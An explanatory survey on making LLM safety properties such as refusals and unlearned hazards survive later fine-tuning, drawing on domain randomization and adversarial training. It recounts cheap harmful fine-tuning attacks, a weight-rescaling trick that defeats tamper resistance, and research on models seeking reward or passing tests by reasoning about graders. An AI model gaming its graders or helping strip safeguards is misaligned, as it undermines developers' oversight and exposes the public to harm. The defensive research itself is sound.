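# Choosing simulated training environments when a safety property must survive unknown future training

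## The problem: a safety property that must survive training nobody has specified

Developers train large language models partly for safety properties, which should hold whatever else about the model changes. For example, a model should refuse to give instructions for making a weapon, or should lack certain hazardous knowledge. The model is usually trained again afterward. The developer retrains it for new products, customers adapt it to their own work, and if anyone can download the weights, strangers may retrain it deliberately to remove the safeguard. Any of these later rounds can weaken the property, and nobody knows their data, method or length at the time of the safety training. A developer can still simulate a few plausible later rounds, check whether the safeguard holds, and perhaps train the model until it does. But it is hard to decide which rounds to simulate, and to know what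 passing those few implies about all the others.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safety metrics

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss), and shifts the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer is the rule that computes the shift, and the learning rate scales it.

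Fine-tuning is further training of a model that somebody has already trained. In supervised fine-tuning the data pair requests with wanted answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the wanted answers most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

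Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $u_i$ is the user's request, and $s_i$ is the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the request. Nothing in the sum rewards the model for keeping its earlier behavior on requests outside the data.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on the wanted answers. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a cycle in which the platform samples several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and an update nudges the model toward higher-scoring answers. Both kinds of fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small part. The usual way to train fewer weights is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

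To know whether a safety property survived, a developer needs a number, the safety metric. For refusals, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the share of a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer from the model:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{a judge rates the model's answer to } x \text{ unsafe}\big]$$

The metric $S(\theta)=1-\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)$, where ASR is the attack success rate, is higher for safer models. When the safety property is that a model lacks certain knowledge, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses the error rate on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Random guessing gets a quarter of them right, so a model with none of this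 knowledge would have an error rate of about 75%.

### How ordinary fine-tuning came to look dangerous

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's safety even when the data had no harmful intent behind it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on datasets including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after a single pass over the data, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat, which they had trained with the officially recommended batch size and learning rate. The share rose somewhat less in both models after training on Dolly.

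This still happens in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on benign data, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts writing a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses. Anyone reading the two datasets would consider both harmless.

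Cao and colleagues also found a hint of what breaks during fine-tuning. They fitted a simple linear classifier to each original model's internal states just after the model had read a request, and it still separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned version. The models had kept the distinction but acted on it less. Refusal rates alone cannot show this, which is a reason to treat any safety metric as a partial measure of the underlying property.

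### The formal statement

A training environment is a map $T$ that takes weights $\theta$ and returns $T(\theta)$, the weights after the later training. A complete specification of $T$ includes the data, objective, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps, and which weights may change. Strictly, it also includes the random seed. In the runs of Cao and colleagues, three fine-tunes that differed only in seed ended a median of 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and in one case 26.

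With $S$ as the safety metric and $C$ as a measure of general capability, the developer wants weights such that

$$S(T(\theta)) \ge s \ \text{ for every } T\in\mathcal{T}, \qquad C(\theta)\ge c,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of later trainings that might happen and $s$ and $c$ are the lowest acceptable levels. Tamirisa and colleagues pose the problem this way for deliberate attacks, and they explain why capability has to appear in it. A developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, and would then have nothing worth releasing. For customers' fine-tuning one might add that $T$ should still teach the customer's task, since a model that no training can change is safe in a way few people would pay for.

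The hard part is specifying $\mathcal{T}$. The developer cannot list its members, and cannot let it contain everything, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's compute. Their attacker may fine-tune for, say, 500 steps, but will not use a significant fraction of the compute used in the original training, because with that much the attacker could build an unguarded model from scratch.

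Even inside such a boundary there are far too many environments to run, so the developer picks a proxy set $T_1,\dots,T_k$ of simulated environments to stand in for the rest of $\mathcal{T}$. The developer's only direct evidence about durability is the $k$ numbers $S(T_1(\theta)),\dots,S(T_k(\theta))$.

### The axes on which later training can differ

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the data, and the effect is hard to predict. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with one LoRA recipe and found that Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect on refusals in most cases, but the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Small additions to the data also matter. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples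 of refusals into the Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. Using 1,000 examples gave no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%.

Future training may also differ in its objective. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer is right, improved reasoning without degrading safety. This may be because, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) notes, a model learning from its own outputs can only strengthen behaviour it already produces, so a model that rarely produces harmful answers gives the training little to reinforce. But the same paper finds that earlier safety training can increase or reduce later harm depending on how the reinforcement learning environment is built, so a single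 proxy environment cannot represent all reinforcement learning.

Optimizer settings and training length can affect how much safety a model loses. In the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7b-Chat lost more of its safety when the researchers raised the learning rate or shrank the batch. More passes over the data did not reliably make the loss worse, so a developer who assumes that the longest run is the harshest test may be wrong.

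Future training may also vary in which weights it changes. In the Cao experiments, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training on instruction data (nine runs), and with 54% to 84% after training that updated all its weights (nine runs). The two recipes also used different learning rates, so the gap is not due only to how many weights were updated.

Last comes the order of stages. Training steps do not commute, and a toy model from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, makes it easy to see why. Let the model be a single number that starts at 0. One training example pulls it toward a harmful value $Y$, and all the others pull it back to 0. With step size $\eta$ and $n$ steps in total, of which $r$ come after the harmful one, the model ends at

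$$\theta=\eta(1-\eta)^{r}\,Y .$$

For $\eta=0.1$ and $n=10$, the result is $0.1Y$ if the harmful example comes last and about $0.039Y$ if it comes first, even though the data are identical. Later examples partly overwrite earlier ones, which is a problem for safety training because it usually precedes the training nobody has specified. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes this pattern in real models, where safety from one stage can decline in the next, and quickly if the later supervised data contain little or no safety material.

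It does not always happen, though. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness, on tasks where the model uses simulated tools and the danger is a harmful action, such as deleting important files. To measure what was left, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

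The result was 84%. Plaut suspects that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in such tasks, and that the safety-trained model was therefore already close to a good solution for helpfulness. The training method may also have contributed, because it penalizes drift from the starting model, which in the second stage was the safety-trained one. The 84% is not a general constant, but it shows that later training does not always wipe out the effects of earlier training.

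Even five values on each of seven axes would give 78,125 environments. A developer also cannot safely vary one axis at a time, because the axes interact with each other and with the model, as the odd result for OLMo-2-13B suggests. Casper and colleagues state that there is no general understanding yet of which configurations a stress test needs and which are redundant.

### Who does the later training

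The developer will do some of the later training. This is the easiest case, because the developer can see the result and repair it before release. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a small Claude model on documents about the company's written principles for Claude, followed by supervised fine-tuning, and found that the gains in alignment lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. The test was mild, because they used reinforcement learning environments that target harmlessness. They also warn that the mix of environments for building capabilities is changing and growing fast, so developers cannot assume that standard safety data will generalize as well as before. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about systems that help produce their own successors, and leave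 open whether protection at one checkpoint survives a long sequence of dissimilar updates.

Customers are a second source of later training. They want a better coding assistant or a chatbot for a school, and if they weaken a safeguard, they do it by accident and may never notice. Some of this training is moving to where developers can't see it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, in May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that hadn't used it before, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model, and its developer cannot inspect the data, choose the settings or test the outcome.

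Unlike the other two, an adversary picks $T$ after seeing $\theta$, and picks it because it does damage. This can cost very little. Qi and colleagues raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Another set of ten examples, which contained nothing explicitly harmful and only taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent", raised the rate to 87.3%. They also point out that an attacker could search for the entirely benign dataset that does the most harm. Inspecting the data may therefore not reveal whether a customer or an adversary chose it.

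### Average, quantile and worst case

These differences decide what a developer should try to maximize. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, laid out the options for a problem of the same shape, in which an image classifier learns from a few wildlife cameras and must then work on cameras it has never seen. With $Q$ as a probability distribution over later trainings, the goals translate as follows:

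- Average: maximize $\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\,[S(T(\theta))]$.
- Quantile: maximize the level $s$ for which $\Pr_{T\sim Q}\big(S(T(\theta))\ge s\big)\ge\alpha$.
- Worst case: maximize $\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}} S(T(\theta))$.

Suppose a hundred customers each fine-tune a model. Of the resulting models, 95 still refuse 99% of harmful requests, and the other five refuse only 10%. The average refusal rate is still high, at 94.6%. The quantile at $\alpha=0.9$ is 99%, but at $\alpha=0.96$ it is 10%, the same as the worst case.

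For the developer's own training and for ordinary customers, an average or a quantile makes sense, because nobody is selecting environments for the harm they do. A quantile seems better than an average when each weakened copy can do harm by itself, because it fixes the share of customers whose safeguard must work, and excellent results elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. But both need a distribution $Q$, and Eastwood and colleagues assume that the environments seen in training and those met later are drawn from the same one. That is a strong assumption for later training. Nobody can include a method in $Q$ that hasn't been invented yet, and the fast-changing mixes that Kutasov and colleagues describe pose a milder form of the same problem.

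An attacker who can find one of the five bad environments will use it every time, so its frequency among honest customers does not measure the risk. Rosati and colleagues express guarantees as bounds on the number of training steps an attack needs, and a guarantee for a whole family of attacks has to hold for the fastest one. That attack may begin with a change to the weights that no survey of customers would reveal. They tested a model trained without hazardous biology texts, which seemed slow to learn such material afterwards. Multiplying some of its attention weights by 8 and dividing others by 8 leaves every output the same and takes one pass over those weights. After that change, the same 293 steps of fine-tuning brought the model to 69.3% accuracy on the attack's training questions, up from 58.5% without it. This matched a model that had read the hazardous texts.

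Eastwood and colleagues stress that nobody can solve the worst-case problem from a finite number of environments without restrictions on how the environments may differ. A claim that a safeguard is secure therefore holds only within its stated limits. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates average-case safety from worst-case security, and compares security claims to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 label certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes.

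### Two ways to fail

A safeguard can fail on the proxy set, with $S(T_i(\theta))<s$ for some $i$ the developer ran. A single fine-tuning run on Alpaca would have exposed this kind of failure in the refusal training of 2023. The developer can see such a failure, and the remedy is better safety training, such as training against simulated attacks.

The safeguard may also hold on $T_1,\dots,T_k$ but break under some other $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$. More training on the same proxies will not help here, and may hurt if the model comes to resist those runs by relying on a peculiarity they share. Independent re-tests have found this failure in published defences, sometimes after a change as small as shuffling the order of the attack data. The developer needs proxies with better coverage, where coverage is the share of plausible future environments in which a safeguard that passes on the proxy set also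 holds. Proxy scores cannot reveal the problem, since they look the same for a safeguard that would hold almost anywhere and for one that holds only on the $k$ proxies. To tell the two apart, a developer needs held-out environments, which play no part in the safety training and differ from the proxies in ways that matter.

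## Drawing the environments at random: domain randomization

Robotics researchers face a similar problem. Training a robot by trial and error takes many attempts, and real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, so much of the training happens in a simulator. No simulator gets friction, motor strength and lighting exactly right, and a robot's controller can come to depend on the errors. A popular remedy is domain randomization, in which researchers vary the simulator at random during training in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. A language model developer could fill a proxy set the same way, by choosing a proxy distribution over later trainings and drawing from it.

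### One policy, many simulated worlds

A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to its next action. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it earns a reward. In the basic form, which Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, call uniform domain randomization, the method has four steps:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary, and a range for each.
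2. At the start of every episode, draw each parameter uniformly from its range and build an environment with those values.
3. Let the policy attempt the task there, and update its weights toward higher reward.
4. After enough episodes, run the finished policy on the real robot with no further training.

Mehta and colleagues varied eight parameters, two per joint, for a four-jointed arm that had to touch a goal. One of the two was the joint's maximum torque, which they drew from a range of one to four times its default.

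With $\xi$ for the drawn parameters, $p$ for the distribution and $J(\pi_\theta,\xi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi_\theta$ earns in environment $\xi$, the method solves

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta,\xi)\big].$$

Domain randomization aims for good average performance across randomly drawn environments, and a good average can hide rare failures. The reward function stays the same, and only the world around the robot changes.

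### The support condition

Domain randomization assumes that the real world's parameters have positive probability under the training distribution, or lie in its support. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) writes this hypothesis as $p(\xi_{\text{real}})>0$. A continuous parameter takes any exact value with probability zero, so in that case the paper instead requires the distribution to give positive probability to a region around the real values in which no policy's performance changes much.

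Under this condition there is a theory of how much a policy loses in the move to reality. In 2021 Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, defined the gap as the shortfall against the best policy for the real environment:

$$\text{gap}=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\xi_{\text{real}})-J(\pi_{\theta^*},\xi_{\text{real}})$$

They proved that if the simulator can produce the real environment, then under fairly mild conditions the gap grows more slowly than the length of the episode, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer, without any training in the real world. The result depends on a policy with memory, which can use the early part of an episode to identify its environment (how heavy an object is, for example) and then act accordingly.

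Meeting the support condition does not guarantee good performance after a finite training run. Mehta and colleagues trained policies for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft softly, and varied only the strength of the main engine. The default strength is 13, and weaker engines make landing harder. One policy trained on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20. It spent about a quarter of its episodes between 8 and 11 but still failed at the low end, even though its training met the support condition at every strength tested. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range. Training with one hard episode in a million would also meet the condition, but a policy would learn almost nothing from such rare episodes.

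The condition isn't strictly necessary either. The policy trained only on engine strengths between 8 and 11 also handled stronger engines. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the researchers trained with friction and damping at 0.67 to 1 times their defaults and tested at 0.5 to 0.67 times, outside the training range, where the puck slides further. Policies whose training concentrated on the hardest permitted settings beat the uniformly trained ones in all but one of the test regions. How often hard environments come up in training seems to matter at least as much as whether the real environment lies inside the ranges.

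### Who or what picks the distribution

At first people picked the randomization ranges by hand. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. Hand-picking works when the designer guesses well, but Mehta and colleagues complain that after a bad guess the transfer fails and researchers adjust the ranges by trial and error without learning what went wrong.

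When real-world tests are possible, their results can guide the choice of distribution. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, use two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy on environments drawn from the current distribution. The outer search measures that policy in the target environment and adjusts the distribution's means and variances to improve the result. The researchers tested this on two simulated walking robots, varying 9 parameters for one and 15 for the other. Compared with a default distribution centered on the training simulator's own values, the tuned distribution raised average performance over five random seeds by 102% for one robot and 80% for the other. The smallest improvements were 28% and 19%. A second physics simulator stood in for the real world, so the experiments show that the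 choice of distribution matters a great deal, but not how well the tuning works on hardware.

Active domain randomization needs no access to the target. It looks for environments that are currently hard for the policy. A sampler proposes parameter settings, and the policy attempts the task once in the proposed environment and once in the default one. A discriminator, a small network that learns to tell environments apart, predicts from the record of each attempt which environment produced it. A correct prediction means the policy behaves differently in the proposed environment, and the sampler receives a reward. The policy trains only on the proposed environments. As it improves there, the two records become harder to tell apart and the sampler moves on. In Lunar Lander, the sampler drew almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had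 mastered them, then turned to weak ones. Mehta and colleagues also moved five policies per method onto two real robots and tested each on 25 goals in every setting. The active policies did as well as the uniform ones or better, and their results varied less.

The distribution can also grow with the policy's ability. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, in 2019, OpenAI started from a single environment and widened a parameter's range whenever the policy did well at its edge, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time after scrambles that took 15 rotations to undo, and 20% of the time after the hardest scrambles. In 2023 Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turned the same idea into an optimization problem. Their algorithm, DORAEMON, looks for the most spread-out distribution on which the policy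 still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathcal{H}(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\xi\sim p}(\text{success})\ge\alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of spread, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable success rate. Both methods limit the randomization to what the policy can learn. The final ranges therefore reflect what the policy can handle, and real conditions may still fall outside them.

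### Ranges that are too wide

A very wide range, chosen because the real parameters are unknown, can ruin training if it includes environments that are almost impossible to solve. Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength in Lunar Lander vary from 6 to 20, but below about 8 the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, whatever the policy does. The active sampler kept proposing these environments because the policy always performed poorly there, and training produced useless policies. Raising the lower limit to 8 fixed the problem. The failure was easy to diagnose because a histogram of the sampler's proposals piled up at the weak end. Uniform sampling would have used a seventh of all episodes on the same settings without any visible sign of the problem.

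Wide ranges can do harm even when every environment is solvable. In the puck task, the policy trained with uniform sampling learned good behavior early, then lost it as training continued on a random mix of easy and hard settings.

Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the number of varied parameters. One reason may be that hard environments become rarer. If the hard environments are those in the lowest quarter of every range, a quarter of uniform draws are hard with one parameter. With eight, the share is $0.25^8$, or one in 65,536. The arm with eight parameters trained for a million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, or roughly 10,000 episodes, so a uniform sampler would probably never have drawn one of these hard environments.

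Narrow ranges lose coverage just as quickly. Suppose a developer varies six aspects of later training and sets each range to contain 90% of what future training will use. If the six are independent, the share of future runs inside all the ranges at once is

$$0.9^6\approx 0.53.$$

If the axes are independent, each range must contain 98.3% of its axis for 90% of runs to fall inside every range. With dependent axes, ranges that each contain 90% of their axis could jointly include anywhere from 40% of runs, if the misses never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. These shares equal coverage only if the safeguard holds everywhere inside the ranges and nowhere outside them. The Lunar Lander results suggest that assuming it holds everywhere inside is optimistic.

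### How many environments it takes

Generalization can be measured more cleanly in video games than in robots, because a program can generate as many levels as needed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some games took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the benchmark measures generalization within a distribution, which is the easier part of the developer's problem.

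*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) comes closer to the problem of later training, since its agents learn one set of tasks and then train on another. In a continuous control problem, raising the number of tasks in the first set from 1 to 1,000 moved the transfer gap on the second set from about −0.95 to −0.5, where zero means no gap. Backward transfer, which measures how the later training affects performance on the first set, rose from about −0.8 to roughly 0, so the later training left earlier learning largely intact, as a safety developer would want. This took many tasks, though, and in another test environment the result depended on the kind of variety. More topologies in the first set helped the agents keep what they had learned, but more layouts or more assignments of objects had no visible effect. Diversity also inhibited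 continual learning, so variety may be a drawback in a model that customers will go on training.

*TRON* (2026), a system for training models to reason about images, provides similar evidence. After training on one group of environments, models improved more on tasks that needed the same underlying capability than on tasks that only looked similar. Its designers say they cannot reliably predict which capabilities a future task will demand, so they built 520 environments across five groups of abilities. For fine-tuning, this suggests choosing proxies that damage a safeguard in different ways. If fifty instruction datasets on different topics all weaken refusals in the same way, they may amount to a single proxy.

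### Random fine-tuning runs

For fine-tuning, the policy's weights correspond to the language model's weights $\theta$, the drawn environment to a later training $T$, and the reward to the safety metric. The developer maximizes the average of that metric over trainings drawn from a proxy distribution $p$.

A developer might draw a dataset from a pool of fifty, a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, a run length between 50 and 5,000 steps, and a choice between LoRA and training all the weights. After the run, the developer measures how many harmful requests the model still refuses. The developer can use these runs as a test or as part of safety training.

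Small choices in $p$ matter here, as they do in robotics. A uniform draw between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ gives a learning rate above $10^{-5}$ about 91% of the time, so runs with low learning rates are rare. Drawing the exponent uniformly instead makes each factor of ten equally likely. Drawing each setting independently also produces combinations that few competent customers would use, such as a learning rate suited to LoRA in a long run that updates every weight. Vuong and colleagues raise the same concern about their own distribution, which treats each parameter separately, and suggest using distributions that capture how the parameters depend on one another.

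Some training runs, like the engine that is too weak to land, make success impossible. Enough harmful data will strip any safeguard, and a high enough learning rate will wreck the model. If such runs dominate the draws, they provide no useful signal for safety training, which may then produce a model that resists change because it can no longer do much of anything. Widening the ranges only as the safeguard improves, as OpenAI did for the robot hand, should avoid this. A developer who uses an active sampler could also check where its proposals cluster and ask whether any safeguard could hold there.

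Computing time is a harder obstacle. A simulated robot completes thousands of episodes in a training run, but for a language model each draw is a whole fine-tuning run. At one hour per run on a single machine, 10,000 draws would take about 417 days. In practice a developer can manage perhaps dozens of draws, far fewer than the thousands of levels that some Procgen games needed.

### Where fine-tuning differs from robotics

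Roboticists can test a robot in the environment it is meant for, though this is slow. Leibovich and colleagues needed 60 to 75 minutes of robot time to evaluate a single grasping policy, and more than 130 hours for their whole study of over 60 policies. Both the tuning of Vuong and colleagues and the older practice of adjusting randomization ranges by hand depend on such tests. A developer, however, cannot run next year's fine-tuning today to see whether a safety property survives it. After the release of open weights, even a test that reveals a failure comes too late to repair the copies already downloaded.

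Leibovich and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs some real-world data but no real-world trials. They score each policy in simulated environments it never trained on. They also feed it a fixed set of real camera images and check whether its internal activations look like those from training. The product of the two scores ranked policies better than either score alone, and the check on real images was unreliable by itself. Something similar might work for a customer's fine-tuning job, where the developer can compare the uploaded data with the proxy datasets before the run. It would not help with open weights, because the developer never sees the fine-tuning data.

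Datasets also lack the numerical order of a parameter like friction. A friction range from half to twice the default has an obvious meaning, but there is no midpoint between Alpaca and a set of school mathematics problems. A training method that nobody has invented yet is not on any axis, so it has zero probability under $p$ however wide the ranges are. Even the restated support condition, which relies on a region of nearly constant performance, is doubtful for fine-tuning, because changing only the random seed can alter the outcome.

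A robot with memory can also use the early part of an episode to adapt to the world it is in, as the theory of Chen and colleagues requires. A safeguard has no such period of adaptation. It is already in the model's weights when later training begins, and nothing in an ordinary fine-tuning run adapts it to that training.

The most serious difference is that an attacker chooses training runs in response to the safeguard's weaknesses, whereas physical parameters such as gravity don't depend on a robot's policy. If the runs that break a safeguard make up one in 10,000 draws from $p$, the support condition holds and the average safety metric barely moves, but the attacker still succeeds. Developers can use random draws to estimate how a safeguard will fare with customers whose training runs resemble draws from $p$, but against an attacker they have to search for the worst case.

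### Varied training and reward-seeking

Variety may also have a side effect when the safety training itself uses reinforcement learning. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and then acting on it. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. A model may reason that the grader would probably catch faked software test results, and therefore solve the task properly. This is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and the model's good behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

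Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because a trick that works in only one environment gets less practice as the number of environments grows. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, the trick gets 1,000 updates of practice, but over 1,000 environments it gets only 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so if the skill transfers fully, it gets practice from every update.

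*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a separate toy model, gives conditions under which this would happen. Reasoning about reward must help the model on average, and it must transfer between environments at least as well as local skills do. More variety can then make up for a lower starting tendency to seek reward, and the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins follows roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve the reward-seeking route, which the post calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that context-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find. Another noted that arithmetic also generalizes well but isn't reward-seeking. Variety should favor any general habit that increases reward, and developers would want refusing dangerous requests to be such a habit.

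Whether domain randomization helps preserve a safety property depends on the environments. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a toy policy was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. A second, unrewarded trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when it was negatively correlated. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could neither spread nor decline. A developer who draws environments at random should therefore check whether safe behavior correlates with high reward in them, because training on a large, varied set in which caution usually lowers reward could weaken the safety property.

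The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers at all is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from different stages of one model's reinforcement learning, taught each that its grader and some other authority wanted different things, and found that later checkpoints sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on a small scale with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not find the effect. Both experiments varied the amount of reinforcement learning, but neither compared narrow with varied training at equal compute, so the prediction about variety is still open.

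If it is right, it complicates the use of held-out environments. A model that refuses because it has worked out what the grader checks will pass in any held-out environment with a recognizable grader, and so will a model that would refuse anyway. To tell the two apart, a developer needs some held-out environments where nothing suggests that anyone is scoring the answers.

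## Training against the worst case in a defined set

Random draws will probably miss a rare training run that breaks a safeguard, so adversarial training searches for one. The developer defines a set of changes an attacker might make, searches it for one that is damaging to the current model, and trains the model against that change. Most of what researchers know about this method comes from image classifiers, and much of that concerns attacks outside the defined set.

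### The inner search and the outer step

An adversarial example is an image with a change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier choose the wrong label. Let $f_\theta$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with label $y$, $\ell$ the loss and $\Delta$ the set of permitted changes $\delta$. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

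For each batch of images, the inner search starts from a small random change and takes perhaps ten steps that raise the loss, moving back into $\Delta$ whenever a step leaves it. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. For the next batch, the search starts again on the slightly different model.

The set $\Delta$ is usually a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure changes. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance and lies between the two.

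Reinforcement learning has the same problem, with environments in place of images. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) formulates it as a search for the policy with the best reward under the worst environment in an uncertainty set. Xu, Liu and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for a general set, that researchers therefore use sets with a convenient structure, and that choosing the structure is still an open problem. For a safety property, the outer step chooses the weights $\theta$, and the inner step searches for the later training $T$ that leaves $S(T(\theta))$ lowest. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate this inner search with simulated fine-tuning attacks.

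The inner search only approximates the maximum, and a model can learn to defeat the search without becoming robust. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits against gradient-based $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The classifier seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can push a pixel over the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient-based search can't tell which way to move. A model trained against simulated fine-tuning could likewise learn to stall one particular optimizer.

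### Attacks outside the set

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack and tested them on kinds they had not trained against. Their score divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of models trained against that same attack, so 100 means as good as specialized training. To measure robustness to unforeseen attacks, they average the score over six kinds: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes made in JPEG's compressed form, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a textured noise. For models trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the results were:

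| Size of $\ell_\infty$ attacks in training | Score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

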